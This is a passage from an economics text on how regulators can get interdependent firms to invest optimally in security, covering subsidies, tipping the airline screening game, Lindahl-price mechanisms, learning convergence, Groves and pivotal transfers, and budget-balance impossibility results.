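Firm 2's risk function has the same form, and a unit costs each firm 150,000 dollars. At the optimum, each firm buys 0.999 units, and the subsidy is 100,000 dollars per unit. But in a second equilibrium, firm 1 buys 2.996 units and firm 2 buys none. Firm 2 then expects to lose only 2,500 dollars, so a unit is not worth buying even at the subsidised price of 50,000 dollars. The social cost in this equilibrium is 501,860 dollars, compared with 399,573 dollars at the optimum.

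The loss-based charge rules out the lopsided outcome. It makes each firm's marginal calculation the same as the regulator's, so any equilibrium meets the conditions for a social optimum for every firm. If the social cost is smooth and strictly convex, only x* meets them. In the backup example, firm 1 would cut its spending, because its last unit costs 150,000 dollars and saves the two firms only 55,000 combined.

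Neither transfer is enough when risk depends on the weakest link. If all the firms invest the same amount, an increase by one firm alone helps nobody, so the group can settle at any level up to some maximum, as Varian observes. The regulator can get the firms to invest x_i* by paying each one slightly more than its unit cost for every unit up to x_i* and nothing beyond that. Each firm then gains by buying x_i* whatever the others do, and gains nothing by buying more on its own. Charging each firm the average of what the others receive balances the budget. But the firms follow the regulator's target exactly, as they would an order, so any error in the target becomes an error in the outcome.

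### Tipping a yes-or-no game

In Kunreuther and Heal's airline example, where each airline either screens bags or does not, there is a cheaper way out of a bad equilibrium. Suppose the probability of direct loss is 0.1, the probability of contagion is 0.5, the loss is $1 million and screening costs $80,000. The table gives airline 1's total cost in dollars.

| | Airline 2 screens | Airline 2 does not screen |
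|---|---|---|
| Airline 1 screens | 80,000 | 580,000 |
| Airline 1 does not screen | 100,000 | 550,000 |

Airline 1 saves 20,000 dollars by screening if airline 2 also screens, but loses 30,000 dollars by screening if airline 2 does not. It is therefore an equilibrium for both airlines to screen and also for neither to screen, although each airline's costs are 470,000 dollars higher when neither screens.

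A subsidy of just over 30,000 dollars to airline 1 makes screening worthwhile even if its partner does not screen. Once airline 1 screens, airline 2 saves 20,000 dollars by screening without any subsidy. Economists call this tipping, because inducing some participants to switch leads the rest to follow. The regulator can balance its budget exactly by charging airline 2 for the subsidy. Airline 2 owes this charge whether or not it screens, so the charge does not affect its decision. It ends up paying about 110,000 dollars in all, compared with 550,000 before.

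The Pigouvian subsidy would be 450,000 dollars, the amount by which airline 1's screening would cut airline 2's expected loss when neither airline screens. This is fifteen times the payment that tips the game. The smaller payment is enough because the optimum is already an equilibrium, so the regulator only has to move the airlines there from the other equilibrium.

A fine can have the same effect as a subsidy. Kunreuther and Heal note that nobody pays a fine for not screening if it succeeds, whereas a regulator has to pay a subsidy for it to work. In the example, a fine of just over 30,000 dollars removes the bad equilibrium. The loss-based charge also removes it. If an airline is liable for the harm it causes, it would screen at any cost below 600,000 dollars when its partner screens, and at any cost below 500,000 when its partner does not. When both screen, there are no losses in this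 model and so no charges.

Airline 1 might not need the subsidy if it could move first and airline 2 could see what it did. Airline 1 would know that airline 2's best reply is to copy it, so investing would cost it 80,000 dollars and not investing would cost it 550,000. The 30,000-dollar subsidy is the amount needed to persuade an airline to invest when it expects the other not to.

#### Whom to pay

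With more than two airlines, the regulator has to choose which to subsidize. Kunreuther and Heal, in a more general model from 2004, look for the smallest group whose switch to screening makes everyone else follow, which they call the minimum critical coalition. They rank the airlines by the harm each does to the others when it does not screen, and show that the group consists of the airlines at the top of the ranking and is also the cheapest to persuade. The proof assumes that an airline's failure to screen harms all the others equally and that the ranking does not depend on who has already switched.

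In one example, airlines 1 and 2 can each screen for 85 and airline 3 for 200, and an explosion causes a loss of 1,000. Airline 3 is the most likely to pass a bomb on to the others. When nobody screens, the expected losses are 433 each for airlines 1 and 2, and 352 for airline 3. If airline 3 alone screened, it would save only 162, so it needs a subsidy of 38. Once it screens, screening saves airlines 1 and 2 at least 90 each, more than the cost of 85, so they screen too. Subsidising all three separately would take 82. The cheapest plan therefore subsidises only airline 3, although its screening is the most expensive. Airlines 1 and 2 gain enough that they could profitably pay the subsidy themselves.

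The group may need several members. For example, ten identical airlines might each face a direct risk of 0.2, a contagion risk of 0.1, a loss of 1,000 and a screening cost of 185. An airline that screens alone saves 180.9, so a subsidy of just over 4.1 is enough to persuade it. The saving for each of the others then rises only to 182.9, which is still below the cost. After three airlines have switched, the saving reaches 187.0, and the remaining seven follow.

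#### Where tipping fails

Tipping requires that one firm's investment makes investment more attractive to the others. Heal and Kunreuther (2006), in *Supermodularity and Tipping*, show that this property, called increasing differences, is also sufficient. The three identical firms have the opposite property, since each invests less when the others invest more. If the regulator subsidises only firm 1 at 100,000 dollars per unit, firm 1 raises its investment from 0.576 to 1.096 units, but firms 2 and 3 each cut theirs from 0.576 to 0.402. These cuts offset two thirds of firm 1's increase, and the scheme achieves only a third of the possible saving, so in a game like this the regulator has to subsidise every firm.

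Whether a player follows others into investing or free-rides can depend on how well its investment blocks contagion. Screening in the airline game blocks none of the contagion from others, but Chan and Ortiz, in *Computing Nash Equilibria in Generalized Interdependent Security Games*, let an investment block part of it. They find that a player follows others into investing only if the probability that its investment fails to stop contagion is greater than one minus the player's direct risk. Otherwise the player free-rides, becoming less willing to invest as others invest.

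In the two-airline example, where the direct risk is 0.1, an airline stops being a follower once its screening catches more than 10% of the bombs that arrive from its partner. If it catches 20%, screening saves an airline 150,000 dollars when its partner does not screen and 100,000 when it does. At a cost of 80,000, both screen without a subsidy. At a cost of 120,000, one screens and the other free-rides. A payment that persuades one airline to screen lowers the other's saving from screening to 100,000, which is less than the cost.

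When all the players are followers, Chan and Ortiz find an equilibrium by starting with nobody investing, switching every player that would gain from investing, and repeating until nobody else wants to switch. A regulator could use the same procedure to test a payment plan, by treating the firms it intends to pay as investors from the start and seeing who follows. Networks that mix followers and free-riders are much harder to analyse. Some have no equilibrium in which every player makes a definite choice, and finding out whether one exists is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

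## Finding the optimum through firms' proposals

To set a Pigouvian subsidy, the regulator has to know how much each firm's investment saves the others. The firms are better informed, because each knows its own costs and risks. In the externality mechanism, the firms propose the investments and the prices, and the regulator only puts their proposals into a fixed formula. In the 2013 paper, Naghizadeh and Liu adapted it from a mechanism the economist Leonid Hurwicz published in 1979.

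### Lindahl prices

The mechanism works by giving each firm a personal price for security. Take three firms that all rely on a system that firm 1 runs. Only firm 1 can invest in protecting it, at 200,000 dollars per unit, and each firm expects to lose

f_i(x) = 1,000,000 · exp(−x_1)

Without a scheme, firm 1 invests until its own expected loss is 200,000 dollars, which takes ln(5) ≈ 1.609 units. At the social optimum, it invests until the three expected losses add up to 200,000 dollars, or 66,667 each, which takes ln(15) ≈ 2.708 units.

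An extra unit at the optimum is worth 66,667 dollars to each firm. If each firm pays that much for every unit, the three payments exactly cover the cost. At this price, each firm would choose the optimal total of 2.708 units, since a further unit would save it less than 66,667 dollars. Economists call these personal prices Lindahl prices, after Erik Lindahl. Firms that value security differently face different prices, but at those prices they all want the same total.

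The regulator cannot find the prices by asking firms what they have at risk, because a firm can gain by understating it. Groves and Ledyard (1977), in *Optimal Allocation of Public Goods*, describe a government that asks people what a public good is worth to them and charges each person the reported amount. In the example, firm 2 could claim to have nothing at risk. The regulator would then aim for ln(10), or 2.303, units, and firm 2 would pay nothing and expect to lose 100,000 dollars. If it told the truth, its expected loss and payments would total 247,203 dollars.

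### The proposals and the tax

In the externality mechanism, each firm sends the regulator two lists. One gives the investment it proposes for every firm, including itself, and the other gives a price for each firm's investment, which cannot be negative. Let y_ik be the investment that firm i proposes for firm k, and π_ik the price that it proposes for that investment. The regulator averages the investment proposals and tells each firm to buy the result:

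x_k = (y_1k + y_2k + ... + y_Nk) / N

To calculate the taxes, the regulator arranges the firms in a circle, so that firm 1 follows firm N. Firm i pays a price term plus a penalty minus a refund, and each is a sum over all firms k:

- price term: (π_i+1,k − π_i+2,k) · x_k
- penalty: π_i,k · (y_i,k − y_i+1,k)²
- refund: π_i+1,k · (y_i+1,k − y_i+2,k)²

Under the price term, firm i pays for every firm's investment at personal prices set by the next two firms in the circle. Firm i cannot change these prices, so it gains nothing by understating its benefit. This requires at least three firms, because with two firms one of the next two would be firm i itself.

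The penalty grows with the gaps between firm i's investment proposals and the next firm's, and firm i's own price proposals determine the weight on each gap. The refund equals the next firm's penalty. Firm i cannot influence the refund, so the refund does not affect its choices.

The taxes sum to zero whatever the firms propose. Each firm's price proposals enter one other firm's price term with a plus sign and another's with a minus sign, so the price terms cancel. Each firm's penalty equals the refund to the firm before it in the circle, so the penalties and refunds cancel too.

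### Why every equilibrium is the social optimum

Suppose the firms' proposals form a Nash equilibrium. Firm i's price proposals affect its own tax only through its penalty. If it disagreed with the next firm about some investment and proposed a positive price for it, it could cut its tax by proposing a price of zero. At equilibrium, then, either the two firms agree about that investment or firm i's price for it is zero. Both make the penalty zero. This is true of every firm, so the refunds are zero too, and only the price term is left:

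t_i = l_i1 x_1 + l_i2 x_2 + ... + l_iN x_N

Here l_ik is firm i's personal price for firm k's investment.

Any firm can also bring about any investment profile z on its own. The regulator averages the proposals, so firm i can propose N times z minus the sum of the other firms' proposals, and avoid the penalty by proposing prices of zero. At equilibrium no firm gains by doing this, so for every firm i and every profile z,

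f_i(x) + c_i x_i + (l_i1 x_1 + ... + l_iN x_N) ≤ f_i(z) + c_i z_i + (l_i1 z_1 + ... + l_iN z_N)

Adding these inequalities over all the firms removes the prices, because the personal prices for any one firm's investment sum to zero. The social cost of x is therefore no higher than that of z. Since z can be any profile, x is the social optimum.

Naghizadeh and Liu include the penalty to bring the firms' proposals together, but a firm can always avoid it by proposing a price of zero. The proof does not require the proposals to agree.

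They also show that there is always an equilibrium in which every firm proposes x* and the differences between the price proposals equal the required personal prices. In the example, firm 1 could propose a price of 66,667 dollars, firm 2 a price of zero and firm 3 a price of 133,333. Firms 2 and 3 each face a personal price of 66,667 dollars. Firm 1's personal price is −133,333 dollars, because it pays the 200,000 dollars for each unit and receives the other firms' shares. If all three firms raised their price proposals by the same amount, the taxes would not change. Many sets of messages are therefore equilibria, but they all lead to the same investment.

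In the 2015 paper, Naghizadeh and Liu work out the equilibrium tax. With constant unit costs it is

t_i = −(the sum of x_k · ∂f_i/∂x_k over all firms k, including i) − c_i x_i

Each firm gets back everything it spent on security, and then pays for all the security in the network, including its own, at the rate at which it benefits. For the three identical firms in the earlier example, the refund equals the payment, so the net transfer is zero, as under the balanced subsidy.

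### Who gains

The three firms that depend on firm 1's system start from different positions but end up with the same total cost.

| | Total cost with no scheme (dollars) | Security spending at optimum (dollars) | Transfer paid (dollars) | Total cost under the mechanism (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 | 521,888 | 541,610 | −361,073 | 247,203 |
| Firm 2 or 3 | 200,000 | 0 | 180,537 | 247,203 |
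| All three | 921,888 | 541,610 | 0 | 741,610 |

The group saves 180,278 dollars, but firms 2 and 3 are each 47,203 dollars worse off than if the regulator had done nothing. Setting z to zero in the inequality above shows that under Lindahl prices, no firm pays more than it would lose if nobody bought any security, which is 1 million dollars per firm in the example. But even without a scheme, firm 1 would buy 1.609 units for its own sake, and firms 2 and 3 would benefit for free.

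Fixed side payments can leave every firm better off. Firm 1 gains 274,685 dollars from the mechanism, so it could give each of the others any amount between 47,203 and 137,342 dollars and all three would still gain. With payments of 107,296 dollars, each firm ends up 60,093 dollars better off than with no scheme. But as with the side payments under the balanced subsidy, the regulator can set the amounts only if it knows what the firms would have paid without the scheme, the kind of information the mechanism was supposed to make unnecessary. It is also unclear whether firms 2 and 3, even with the payments, would stay in the scheme if they were free to leave.

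### What the firms have to know

The regulator can run the formula without knowing any firm's costs or risks, but it has to make sure that firms buy what it tells them to, because the tax depends on their proposals and not on their purchases. After receiving its 361,073 dollars, firm 1 could save about 86,400 dollars by buying only 1.609 units.

It is less clear whether the firms can find the equilibrium. Chen (2002), in *A family of supermodular Nash mechanisms implementing Lindahl allocations*, notes that theories of this kind assume that the participants are fully informed about one another and only the designer lacks this information. Such participants could calculate the equilibrium messages directly. The firms in Naghizadeh and Liu's model know only their own costs and risks, so they have to adjust their proposals over many rounds, and the 2013 paper leaves open how this would work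 and when the proposals would converge.

The formula gives reasons to doubt that firms' proposals would lead to the optimum. The personal price that firm 1 pays depends on the proposals of firms 2 and 3, neither of which knows how much firm 1 benefits. No firm gains by proposing a price above zero, since its price proposals can only add to its own penalty. At equilibrium the penalties are zero, so firms are indifferent about the prices they propose and have no reason to propose the right ones.

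Suppose the three firms are at the equilibrium described above and firm 2 mistakenly proposes 2 units instead of 2.708. The average falls to 2.472 units, and the taxes become:

| | Price term (dollars) | Penalty (dollars) | Refund (dollars) | Tax (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 | −329,604 | 33,422 | 0 | −296,182 |
| Firm 2 | 164,802 | 0 | 0 | 164,802 |
| Firm 3 | 164,802 | 0 | 33,422 | 131,380 |

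The budget still balances, but firm 1 pays for firm 2's mistake and firm 3 collects the money. Firm 2 might even do this on purpose. It loses only about 2,000 dollars, while firm 3 gains about 31,400, so the two could share a profit at firm 1's expense, and a Nash equilibrium does not rule out such deals.

If the mistake was genuine, it causes trouble in the next round when each firm responds as well as it can to the messages it has just seen. Firms 1 and 3 each raise their investment proposal to 3.416 units to make up for firm 2's shortfall. Their proposals now differ from those of the next firm in the circle, so each cuts its price proposal to zero to avoid a penalty. Firm 2 was already proposing a price of zero, so all the personal prices are now zero. Firms 2 and 3 then always want more security, because it costs them nothing.

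Smaller steps do not solve the problem. If firms change a price proposal only when this lowers their tax, the proposals can fall but never rise. Once firm 3's proposal falls below 133,333 dollars, firm 1 can no longer receive the payment it needs, because firm 2 cannot propose a negative price.

### Mechanisms designed to converge

*Distributed Mechanism Design with Learning Guarantees* (Sinha and Anastasopoulos, 2017) argues that when participants know only their own preferences, a mechanism should be judged by how many kinds of adjustment lead to its equilibrium. Economists have tried several designs with this aim, mostly for a single public good. The example with one investor fits this case because only firm 1's investment has to be settled.

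The main difficulty is that firms overcorrect. Suppose each of the three firms asks for an amount of security, the regulator adds up the requests, and the firms split the bill equally. The optimum is an equilibrium in which each firm asks for 0.903 units. If each asks for 0.1 less, the total is 0.3 units short, and each firm raises its request by 0.3, assuming the others will not change theirs. The total goes from 2.4 to 3.3 units, then to 1.5 and then to 5.1, with each change twice as large as the last.

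#### Penalties for standing apart

The mechanism in Groves and Ledyard restrains this with a charge for asking for more or less than the others. If m_i is firm i's request and X the total, firm i pays

(c/N) · X + (γ/2) · [((N − 1)/N) · (m_i − the average of the others' requests)² − the variance of the others' requests]

where c is the unit cost and γ sets the size of the charge. The variance is a rebate that firm i cannot influence, and it makes the budget balance whatever the firms request. Laffont and Maskin, in *Nash and dominant strategy implementation*, credit this work with showing that rules can make the Nash equilibria efficient in an economy with public goods. Hurwicz's contribution was to make them Lindahl equilibria as well.

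A larger γ keeps each firm's request closer to the others', so firms correct less. With three firms, errors shrink from round to round if γ is more than three quarters of the curvature of the risk function, the rate at which the savings from an extra unit of security decline. For the exponential function in the example, the curvature equals the expected loss. A γ of just over 50,000 dollars is therefore enough near the optimum, but γ must be more than 750,000 dollars if the firms start with no security. The regulator needs some idea of the size of the losses to choose γ.

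Under Groves and Ledyard's rules, a participant can also end up worse off than if there were no public good. In a large group, a small γ makes the adjustment very unstable, while a large γ makes payoffs so flat that participants have little reason to move towards the equilibrium. Groves and Ledyard did not suggest putting their scheme directly into practice, and named an explicit adjustment process as the next step.

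In 1981 the economist Mark Walker proposed a simpler mechanism that does produce Lindahl prices. Each participant names one number, and the sum is the amount of the public good. Each pays an equal share of the unit cost, adjusted by the difference between the numbers that two of the others name. Because there is no penalty, firms overcorrect again. In the example with three firms, taking small steps towards the best response stops the swings in the total, but near the equilibrium any differences between the firms' numbers still grow from round to round, because each firm's number changes the prices that the other two face.

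#### Requests that reinforce one another

Chen's approach gives the messages increasing differences, the property that makes tipping possible among airlines. When one firm raises its message, the others gain more from raising theirs. Each firm sends a request and an estimate of the total, and pays a penalty if any firm's estimate is wrong. Its price per unit falls when the others ask for more and rises when they estimate a higher total. For suitable parameters, the messages converge to the equilibrium under many kinds of adjustment, including when firms respond to the last round or to the whole history.

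The parameters have to be large if the risk function is sharply curved. In the example, Chen's conditions require each firm's price to fall by at least 3 million dollars per unit that another firm adds to its request. If one firm asks for 0.1 units more and does not change its estimate, each other firm's price drops by at least 300,000 dollars. The price at equilibrium is only 66,667 dollars, so the other firms would receive large payments instead of paying. The budget also may not balance until the firms reach equilibrium.

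Increasing differences alone do not ensure convergence. The usual convergence result for games with increasing differences assumes that messages have upper and lower limits, which these mechanisms do not impose. In *Designing stable mechanisms for economic environments*, Healy and Mathevet (2012) give an example with four participants who start very close to the equilibrium and then move away from it faster and faster. They argue for a stronger property instead. Chen's mechanism still converges because the conditions on its parameters also give it this property.

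#### Responses that shrink errors

That property is contraction. A mechanism is contractive if the best responses to any two sets of messages are closer together than the messages themselves by at least a fixed proportion. Each round of best responses then brings the firms closer to a single equilibrium. They also converge to it if they respond to an average of recent rounds, as long as they eventually ignore the distant past.

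In Healy and Mathevet's mechanism, each firm requests an amount of security and forecasts a slightly scaled-down version of the next firm's request. The regulator provides the average request. A firm pays a penalty if its forecast is wrong, and another if the previous firm forecast its request wrongly. When another firm raises its request, a firm would normally cut its own by the same amount. But its price also falls, which makes it want more security, and the penalties discourage it from moving far from its old request. The regulator sets the parameters so that these effects nearly cancel. With five or more firms, an extra term balances the budget in every round. Healy and Mathevet prove that each firm must submit at least two numbers, since no mechanism with one number per firm can both be contractive and lead to Lindahl prices.

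The guarantee applies only if the curvature of every participant's benefits lies between two limits, which the designer has to know to set the parameters. If the curvature can be arbitrarily close to zero, no contractive mechanism exists, because a small change in price would then lead a participant to change its request by a very large amount.

The exponential risk function has this problem because its curvature is 1 million dollars when there is no security but falls towards zero as investment rises. The regulator could cap total investment, but it would need to know enough about the firms' losses to choose a cap above the optimum. More generally, earlier work showed that no mechanism that leads to Lindahl prices is stable for every set of preferences, so some restriction on the firms' risks is unavoidable.

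Most security games also have several investors, and each one's investment is a separate public good. Healy and Mathevet can treat each good separately only if the benefit of one does not depend on the amount of another. Security investments usually do not meet this condition, because a firm gains less from its neighbours' protection when it is already well protected.

Sinha and Anastasopoulos allow for such interactions in a mechanism where each participant exchanges messages only with its neighbours in a communication network. They prove convergence for the same wide class of adjustments, but assume that each participant's benefits are curved in every direction. A firm whose risk depends on a weighted sum of investments does not satisfy this assumption, because one firm's investment can replace another's without changing that risk. Their convergence result therefore does not cover the weighted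 total effort model, including the three-firm examples in which every firm invests. The mechanism also balances the budget only at equilibrium.

#### Outcomes that firms can accept in every round

Outcomes out of equilibrium matter more if the firms may never settle. *A Simple Market-Like Allocation Mechanism for Public Goods* (Van Essen and Walker, 2015) points out that many earlier mechanisms, including Walker's own from 1981, can produce such outcomes that participants could not afford or would never accept. The externality mechanism can too. If firm 2 mistakenly proposed 20 units in the example, firm 1's penalty would be about $19.9 million.

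In Van Essen and Walker's alternative, each participant states the largest amount of the public good it will agree to and the most it will pay per unit. If the prices add up to at least the unit cost, the group buys the smallest amount that anyone named and returns any excess in the prices to the participants in equal shares. Otherwise it buys nothing. No participant pays more than it offered, and the budget always balances.

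The Lindahl outcome is one of many equilibria. In the example, the firms could get stuck at any total below 2.708 units, because one firm naming a larger amount changes nothing. Every participant can also veto the scheme by naming zero. Firms 2 and 3 would have a reason to do so, because if the scheme collapsed and firm 1 went back to buying 1.609 units for itself, each would pay $200,000 instead of $247,203.

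## Getting firms to report costs and risks truthfully

In the externality mechanism, the firms have to find the right prices through their proposals. The regulator can instead ask each firm for its costs and risks, calculate the optimum from the answers, and set payments that make an honest answer each firm's best choice. A firm then doesn't need to know anything about the others.

### What firms know and why they misstate it

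A firm's unit cost affects only that firm, as does its exposure, meaning how much it stands to lose and how far protection reduces the loss. When each participant's information matters only to itself, economists say the participants have private values. A firm may also know how much danger it poses to others, for instance that attackers are using its servers to reach its customers. This fact affects the customers' risk functions, but the customers don't know it. The methods that work for costs and exposure fail for this kind of information, so we first assume that each firm's private information concerns only itself.

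In the earlier example, three firms rely on a system that only firm 1 can protect. A unit of investment costs 200,000 dollars, each firm expects to lose 1,000,000 · exp(−x_1), and the optimum is 2.708 units. Suppose the regulator reimburses firm 1 at whatever unit cost it reports. If firm 1 reports 300,000 dollars, the regulator aims for only 2.303 units. Firm 1's expected loss rises by 33,333 dollars, but it collects 230,259 dollars more than it spends, so it gains about 196,900 dollars by lying.

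Firm 2 gains by understating its losses when the regulator charges it for its reported benefit, and by exaggerating them when the regulator charges it nothing. If it is charged nothing and claims that it could lose 10 million dollars, the regulator orders 4.094 units of security, which cuts firm 2's expected loss from 66,667 dollars to 16,667. Whoever pays for the security spends 277,000 dollars more.

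In each case, the false report changes the investment, and the firm does not bear the full effect on the others. *Incentive-based Decentralization* gives a general remedy, which is to charge each participant the cost its choice imposes on everyone else, or pay it the benefit its choice brings them.

### Groves transfers

Groves (1973), in *Incentives in Teams*, applied this idea to a company whose head office makes decisions that affect its largely independent divisions. Each division's manager has private information and may gain by misreporting it to the head office. Groves found pay rules that make honesty the best choice, and the head office can apply them without checking the reports. Groves's divisions affect one another only through the head office's decisions, whereas firms in a security game affect one another directly. The method still applies if the regulator chooses every firm's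 investment and the firms carry out those choices.

Each firm reports its cost function, g_i(x) = f_i(x) + c_i x_i. Let r_i be the function that firm i reports, which may be false. The regulator finds the profile x̂ that minimises the sum of the reported functions, tells the firms to buy it, and charges firm i

t_i = (the sum of r_j(x̂) over all other firms j) − h_i

The amount h_i can depend on the other firms' reports but not on firm i's. Firm i's total cost is then

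g_i(x̂) + (the sum of r_j(x̂) over all other firms j) − h_i

Truthful reporting is a dominant strategy, meaning that it is best for each firm whatever the others report, true or false. If firm i reports truthfully, the regulator picks the profile x that minimises g_i(x) plus the others' reported costs, which is the sum firm i wants to minimise. A false report cannot lead the regulator to a profile with a lower sum, and it does not change h_i, so firm i cannot gain by lying.

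The charge resembles the loss-based charge from the case of known costs, but it also includes the other firms' spending on security. It does so because a firm can now influence that spending through its report, which the regulator uses in deciding what to tell the others to buy.

The regulator can give the firms a reason to invest as ordered by recalculating the charge using their actual investments. Firm i then does best by complying if the others do, because x̂ minimises the same sum.

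### The pivotal mechanism

The regulator has to choose h_i. The pivotal mechanism sets it to the lowest total cost that the other firms could reach if the regulator ignored firm i's interests. Each firm then pays the amount by which taking its interests into account raises the other firms' total cost.

If the regulator ignored firm 2, it would order 2.303 units, and firms 1 and 3 would bear a total cost of $660,517. When it includes firm 2's losses, it orders 2.708 units, and the total cost to firms 1 and 3 rises to $674,943. Firm 2 pays the difference of $14,426. The table shows what happens if firm 2 misreports.

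| Loss that firm 2 reports (dollars) | Units ordered | Tax on firm 2 (dollars) | Firm 2's true expected loss (dollars) | Total cost of firm 2 (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.303 | 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 500,000 | 2.526 | 4,629 | 80,000 | 84,629 |
| 1,000,000 (true) | 2.708 | 14,426 | 66,667 | 81,093 |
| 2,000,000 | 2.996 | 38,629 | 50,000 | 88,629 |

If the regulator ignored firm 1's interests, it would order firm 1 to buy security without limit, since firms 2 and 3 pay none of the cost. Their losses would approach zero, so h_1 would be zero and firm 1 would owe 133,333 dollars. Reporting truthfully would still be firm 1's dominant strategy, but its total cost would be 741,610 dollars, more than the 521,888 dollars it would face if it left and protected the system for its own benefit.

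### The reference point in the security version

In the 2015 paper, Naghizadeh and Liu adapt the pivotal mechanism so that no firm wants to leave. They compare the others' costs at the optimum with their costs at the exit equilibrium, where firm i has left and chooses its own best investment:

t_i = (the others' total cost at x*) − (the others' total cost at firm i's exit equilibrium)

If firm 1 leaves, it buys 1.609 units, and firms 2 and 3 together expect to lose 400,000 dollars. At the optimum their expected loss is 133,333 dollars, so firm 1 receives the difference of 266,667 dollars. This lowers its total cost to 341,610 dollars, well below the cost of leaving. Naghizadeh and Liu state that under this tax each firm does best by taking part and investing x_i*, and that both results follow directly from earlier work.

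Both hold under full information, which Naghizadeh and Liu assume when they analyse exit. The regulator then knows the exit equilibrium, and firm i cannot change it. If costs and risks are private, the regulator has to use firm i's report to predict what firm i would do after leaving. The reference point then depends on that report, which violates the condition on h_i, so the proof that truthful reporting is a dominant strategy no longer applies.

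In the example, firm 1 would buy ln(L/c) units of security if it left, where L is its potential loss and c its unit cost. By understating L, firm 1 appears likely to buy less after leaving, which makes its participation seem more valuable to the others.

| Loss that firm 1 reports (dollars) | Predicted units if it leaves | Units ordered | Payment to firm 1 (dollars) | Total cost of firm 1 (dollars) |
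|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 (true) | 1.609 | 2.708 | 266,667 | 341,610 |
| 500,000 | 0.916 | 2.526 | 640,000 | −54,854 |
| 200,000 | 0 | 2.398 | 1,818,182 | −1,247,694 |

Firm 1 would profit most by claiming to have only 200,000 dollars at risk, the point at which it would buy nothing on its own. This lie would earn it more than 1.2 million dollars. Even a small understatement earns it about 40 cents for each dollar understated. Overstating its unit cost works in the same way. Firms 2 and 3 cannot invest in the system whether they stay or leave, so their reports do not affect their own reference points, and honesty remains their dominant strategy.

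The regulator can get firm 1 to report truthfully again by fixing the reference investment in advance, regardless of what the firm reports. If the reference is zero units, the regulator pays firm 1 about 1.87 million dollars. If it is above about 2.21 units, the payment is too small and firm 1 does better by leaving. To choose a level that keeps firm 1 in without greatly overpaying it, the regulator needs an independent estimate of the costs and risks it was trying to learn. Even with the correct exit equilibrium, the regulator collects much less than it pays out under this version.

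### Why honest reports unbalance the budget

The budget problem arises even in a smaller case with two firms. Firm 1 can install a patch that protects firm 2. The patch has a net cost of c to firm 1, after counting any benefit to firm 1 itself, and is worth b to firm 2. Each firm knows only its own figure, while the other firm and the regulator know only that b and c are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 100,000 dollars. The patch is worth installing when b is greater than c, which happens half the time. If the regulator always decided correctly, the expected gain would be 16,667 dollars.

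With the simplest Groves payments, the regulator pays firm 1 the benefit b and charges firm 2 the cost c when it orders the patch. Truthful reporting is a dominant strategy for both firms. Each time the regulator orders the patch, each firm gains b − c and the regulator loses b − c, so its expected loss is 16,667 dollars, equal to the patch's expected net benefit.

Extra charges cannot repair this. To keep the firms honest, an extra charge on firm 1 can depend only on b, and an extra charge on firm 2 only on c. Together they have to raise b − c when the regulator orders the patch, and nothing otherwise. Suppose b may be 40,000 or 80,000 dollars and c may be 20,000 or 60,000. The charges then have to raise:

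| | c = 20,000 | c = 60,000 |
|---|---|---|
| b = 40,000 | 20,000 | 0 |
| b = 80,000 | 60,000 | 20,000 |

There are four charges, one for each value of b and of c. The top-left and bottom-right cases together use each charge once, and so do the top-right and bottom-left cases. Both pairs would therefore raise the same total, but one pair needs 40,000 dollars and the other 60,000.

Every scheme that makes truth dominant and always gets the decision right uses Groves payments, so no other payments would do better. For a given b, firm 1's payment can take only two values, one with the patch and one without, because firm 1 would otherwise choose the report that paid it more. The two values must differ by exactly b, or a firm with a cost close to b would lie. A similar argument applies to firm 2. Green and Laffont (1979) established the general conflict between these payments and an exactly balanced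 budget for public decisions. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) credits William Vickrey with the corresponding result for trade.

### Paying for the expected effect

Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet showed in 1979 that the budget can balance exactly if honesty only has to be a firm's best choice when it expects the others to be honest, which economists call a Bayesian equilibrium. In their expected-externality mechanism, a firm's payment reflects the average effect of its report on the others, calculated before the regulator considers the others' reports.

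In the patch example, if firm 1 reports a cost of 30,000 dollars, the expected benefit to firm 2 is 45,500 dollars, so firm 2 pays firm 1 that amount. If firm 2 reports a benefit of 60,000 dollars, the expected cost to firm 1 is 18,000 dollars, and firm 2 pays firm 1 that amount too. All the money goes from one firm to the other, so the budget balances whatever they report. The part of the payment that depends on one firm's report does not affect the other firm's incentives.

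To see why firm 2 is honest, suppose it reports r. If firm 1 is honest, firm 2 gets the patch with probability r/100,000 and pays r²/200,000 for its own report. Its expected gain is

b · r/100,000 − r²/200,000 − (the payment that depends on firm 1's report)

This is highest when r = b.

The calculation relies on the firms and the regulator sharing the same beliefs. If firm 2 thought that firm 1's cost was equally likely to be any amount up to 50,000 dollars, it would report a benefit of 50,000 dollars when its true benefit was 30,000. Each extra dollar it reported, up to 50,000, would raise the chance of a patch by twice as much as the payment formula assumes. Under Groves payments, reporting truthfully is best for a firm whatever it believes about the others.

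The mechanism also does not ensure that firms want to take part. Firm 2 pays an average of 33,333 dollars for firm 1's reports, whatever firm 2 itself reports, so it expects to lose money unless the patch is worth more than about 81,650 dollars to it. If the patch is worth nothing to it, it expects to lose 33,333 dollars. A fixed payment from firm 1 cannot solve this, because if firm 1's cost is 100,000 dollars, it expects to gain only 16,667 dollars and would not agree to pay more than that.

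### When either firm can refuse

Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that no other set of rules would solve this problem. Their theorem concerns a seller with an object and a buyer who may want it, and the patch fits this description, with c as the seller's value and b as the buyer's. They start from the revelation principle, under which any equilibrium of any bargaining game has the same outcome as some scheme in which the participants report honestly. A result about such schemes therefore covers every way of bargaining.

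Firm 2 can always report a slightly lower benefit than its true benefit b. For it to report truthfully, its expected gain must rise with b at a rate equal to its chance of getting the patch, which is b/100,000 if the regulator always makes the right decision. A firm 2 with no benefit must expect to gain at least zero, or it would refuse to take part. A firm 2 with benefit b must therefore expect to gain at least b²/200,000, which averages 16,667 dollars over all possible values of b. The same argument gives firm 1 an average gain of at least 16,667 dollars. On average, the two firms need 33,333 dollars between them, but the patch creates only 16,667, so someone outside has to supply the other 16,667.

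Without outside money, the best scheme installs the patch only if the benefit exceeds the cost by at least 25,000 dollars. The patch then goes ahead 28 percent of the time instead of 50 percent, and the expected gain is 14,063 dollars. The scheme keeps much of the value because it gives up only the patches worth least.

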